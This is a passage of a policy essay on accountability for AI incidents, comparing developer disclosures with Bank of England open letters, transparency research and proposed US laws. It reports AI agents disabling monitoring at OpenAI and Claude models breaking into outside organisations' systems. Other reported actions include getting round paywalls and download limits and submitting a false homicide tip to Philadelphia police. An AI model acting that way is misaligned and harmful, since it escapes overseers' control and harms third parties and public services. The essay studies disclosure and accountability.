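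OpenAI defended itself by pointing to the detailed reports it had published since the attack, but Bonta uses some of the company's publications as evidence against it. In October, for example, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Supporters of disclosure hope for this kind of accountability, but it also gives a developer's lawyers a good reason to advise against publishing the next report unless the law requires it.

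The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so a company would have to commit at least 400 violations to owe as much as the maximum for one violation of SB 53. But a court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The older law could therefore cost OpenAI much more than SB 53.

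OpenAI's announcement also led its competitor Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. It published them nine days after OpenAI's announcement, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

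In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found a batch that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a much wider search followed, of roughly 481 million transcripts, and found no other case as serious. This is some of the best evidence that one company's disclosure can change what another does. But the readers who responded were experts at a rival developer, and they found the fourth case only because they were preparing to share their records with an outsider.

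### The false tip in Philadelphia

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on less serious incidents. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could download. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

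Anthropic had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model sent the Philadelphia Police Department a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions had banned creating accounts, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

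A false tip that Anthropic's Claude submitted to the police went to a spam folder and never reached a detective, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them, and the department called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". The public would probably never have heard about the tip if the company hadn't disclosed it.

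ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude sent the tip on July 18, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, and Anthropic told the police nine days after that, on October 7. SB 53 did not apply, but Anthropic would have met its 15-day deadline, which starts when a company discovers an incident. New York's 72-hour limit would have made the report about six days earlier. Neither deadline would have led Anthropic to discover the tip sooner, which would have required better monitoring.

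*AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives. Anthropic briefed the White House, began changing how it trains its models, and cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. These changes probably slowed some of its research, but Anthropic chose to make them and had announced them before the city complained in public. The city said that Anthropic "must" strengthen its safeguards, but had no obvious way to check whether the company did.

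### How the Bank of England answers for a miss

Britain's inflation-targeting system leaves less to discretion. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter that includes when the Bank expects inflation to return to target. If inflation is still that far from the target three months later, the Governor must write again. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, replies, and both letters are public.

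Governor Mervyn King wrote the first letter in April 2007, when inflation had reached 3.1 percent. His successors have written many more, including a series during the surge that took inflation to 11.1 percent in October 2022. The House of Commons Treasury Committee questioned Governor Andrew Bailey about the Bank's forecasts in May 2023, and he accepted that there were lessons to learn. That summer the Bank commissioned a review, in which Ben Bernanke recommended publishing alternative scenarios.

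No central bank governor has lost the job over a missed inflation target. New Zealand's 1989 central bank law even allowed the government to dismiss the governor for poor performance, but the governor stayed when inflation rose above the target range in the mid-1990s. In systems that work well, the usual consequence is still that the governor has to explain the failure repeatedly in public to people who can ask follow-up questions.

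| | GPT-5.3-Codex | Hugging Face attack | False police tip | British inflation above 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the problem | A watchdog reading OpenAI's report | Hugging Face | Anthropic | The national statistics office |
| Who pressed for an answer | The watchdog and reporters | The Attorney General, by subpoena | Philadelphia police | The Chancellor and Parliament |
| Who judged the conduct | No official body | A court, which has yet to rule | No official body | Parliament, in public hearings |
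| Result | Bad publicity | Lawsuits and new safeguards | Tests taken offline, changes to training | Public letters and a review of forecasting |

American legislators have had less success in questioning AI developers. On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, said that Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). A Bank of England governor who refused to appear before the Treasury Committee would cause a scandal. Congress can compel witnesses to attend, but it often relies on invitations.

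A state could easily copy the open letter. Whenever a developer's model gained unauthorised access to someone else's computers, the developer would have to publish a letter to the Attorney General explaining the cause, the remedy and the deadline, and write again every three months until the remedy was complete. Nobody would need to measure catastrophic risk to know that a letter was due. But outsiders might never hear about an attack, whereas they learn the inflation figure as soon as the Governor does. Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie guide to SB 53, want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Given the Hugging Face attack, the state should probably start by widening its definition of an incident.

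### Why exposure may change nothing

In *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Jonathan Fox questioned the assumption that openness produces accountability. He argued that exposure works through shame, which doesn't affect some institutions. He distinguished clear transparency, which reveals how an institution behaves, from opaque transparency, which releases information that doesn't reveal this. He also distinguished soft accountability, in which an institution must answer questions, from hard accountability, in which it also faces sanctions or must compensate people. Clear transparency can lead an institution to answer questions, but sanctions require a body with the power to impose them.

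OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-5.3-Codex was fairly clear, though readers had to reach page 29 to find it, and the company responded to critics. No sanction followed. The Hugging Face case could end in hard accountability, but only because a state official went to court.

Voters can impose sanctions on politicians, so elections are a good place to test whether information is enough to produce accountability. In the Metaketa project, independent research teams planned seven coordinated experiments in six countries. They completed six, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. Before an election, they gave randomly chosen voters information about their politicians' performance, such as whether a local government had misspent money, and gave other voters none. The teams agreed in advance how they would combine the results, so they could not pick the most exciting ones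 afterwards.

The researchers also asked voters what they already believed, because whether a fact is good or bad news depends on what a voter expected. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues published the combined results in 2019. On average, neither good nor bad news noticeably changed how likely people were to vote for the incumbent, and both estimated effects were below one percentage point.

In a Brazilian survey, voters strongly punished an imaginary mayor whose accounts auditors had rejected. But telling voters that this had happened to their own mayor had no effect on their votes. Polls that ask whether people would abandon a careless AI company could similarly overstate how many would. In Mexico, leaflets about misspent funds tended to help the party in power, apparently because many voters had expected worse. A bad safety report might likewise have little effect on people who already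 distrust AI companies.

Other evidence from Brazil is more encouraging. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2008) studied federal audits of randomly selected towns. Where auditors reported two cases of corruption, publishing the audit before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about seven percentage points, and the effect was larger in towns with a local radio station. Unlike a leaflet, a broadcast can reach everyone in a town at once, and listeners know that their neighbours have heard it too. The information also came from outside auditors rather than from the mayor.

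The public cannot vote out an AI company the way it can a mayor. Even a scandal that everyone understood could only affect the company through sales, courts or legislation.

### What ordinary people can do

Customers can stop buying, as diners in Los Angeles did when restaurants displayed a poor hygiene grade. No published study appears to have measured whether customers leave an AI developer after a bad disclosure. They have little reason to leave, because cancelling a ChatGPT subscription does not protect Hugging Face from the next attack. Large business customers have more influence and may have asked harder questions in private after July, but outsiders cannot tell.

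Members of the public can also complain to officials, but they may never learn what happens next. The Midas Project made a detailed accusation about a named product and still could not find out whether the state was investigating.

Suing is difficult for most people because only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, and a private person can use the Unfair Competition Law only after losing money or property. According to Liu, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September under a different California law, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and asked for a court order instead of damages. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit". Both this case and Bonta's followed the disclosure of the attack, so they are the clearest evidence so far that disclosure can lead to legal action against an AI developer.

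However, much of the pressure on AI companies has other causes. Before Bonta sued over the attack, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous medical advice, according to Boone. Those lawsuits concern harm to users, and the states could have brought them even if OpenAI had never published a system card. People may also oppose AI because they fear for their jobs or dislike having a data centre nearby. A poll showing that the public distrusts AI companies is therefore weak evidence of a response to disclosure. Such a response should follow the disclosure's publication, refer to what it revealed, and mainly affect the company that published it. Unlike general hostility to AI, the complaint from Philadelphia meets these criteria.

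Citizens can also press their representatives for stronger laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up official evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | What distinguishes it |
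|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties |

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act closely fits the Hugging Face attack. If it became law, a company in Hugging Face's position could claim compensation without first showing that the developer had broken its own safety framework. At the September hearing, Hawley asked why the law should not say that "if you break it, you pay for it". The attack probably strengthened the case for such a rule, though legislators had other reasons to act, including the growing ability of AI models to find software vulnerabilities. But most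 of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028.
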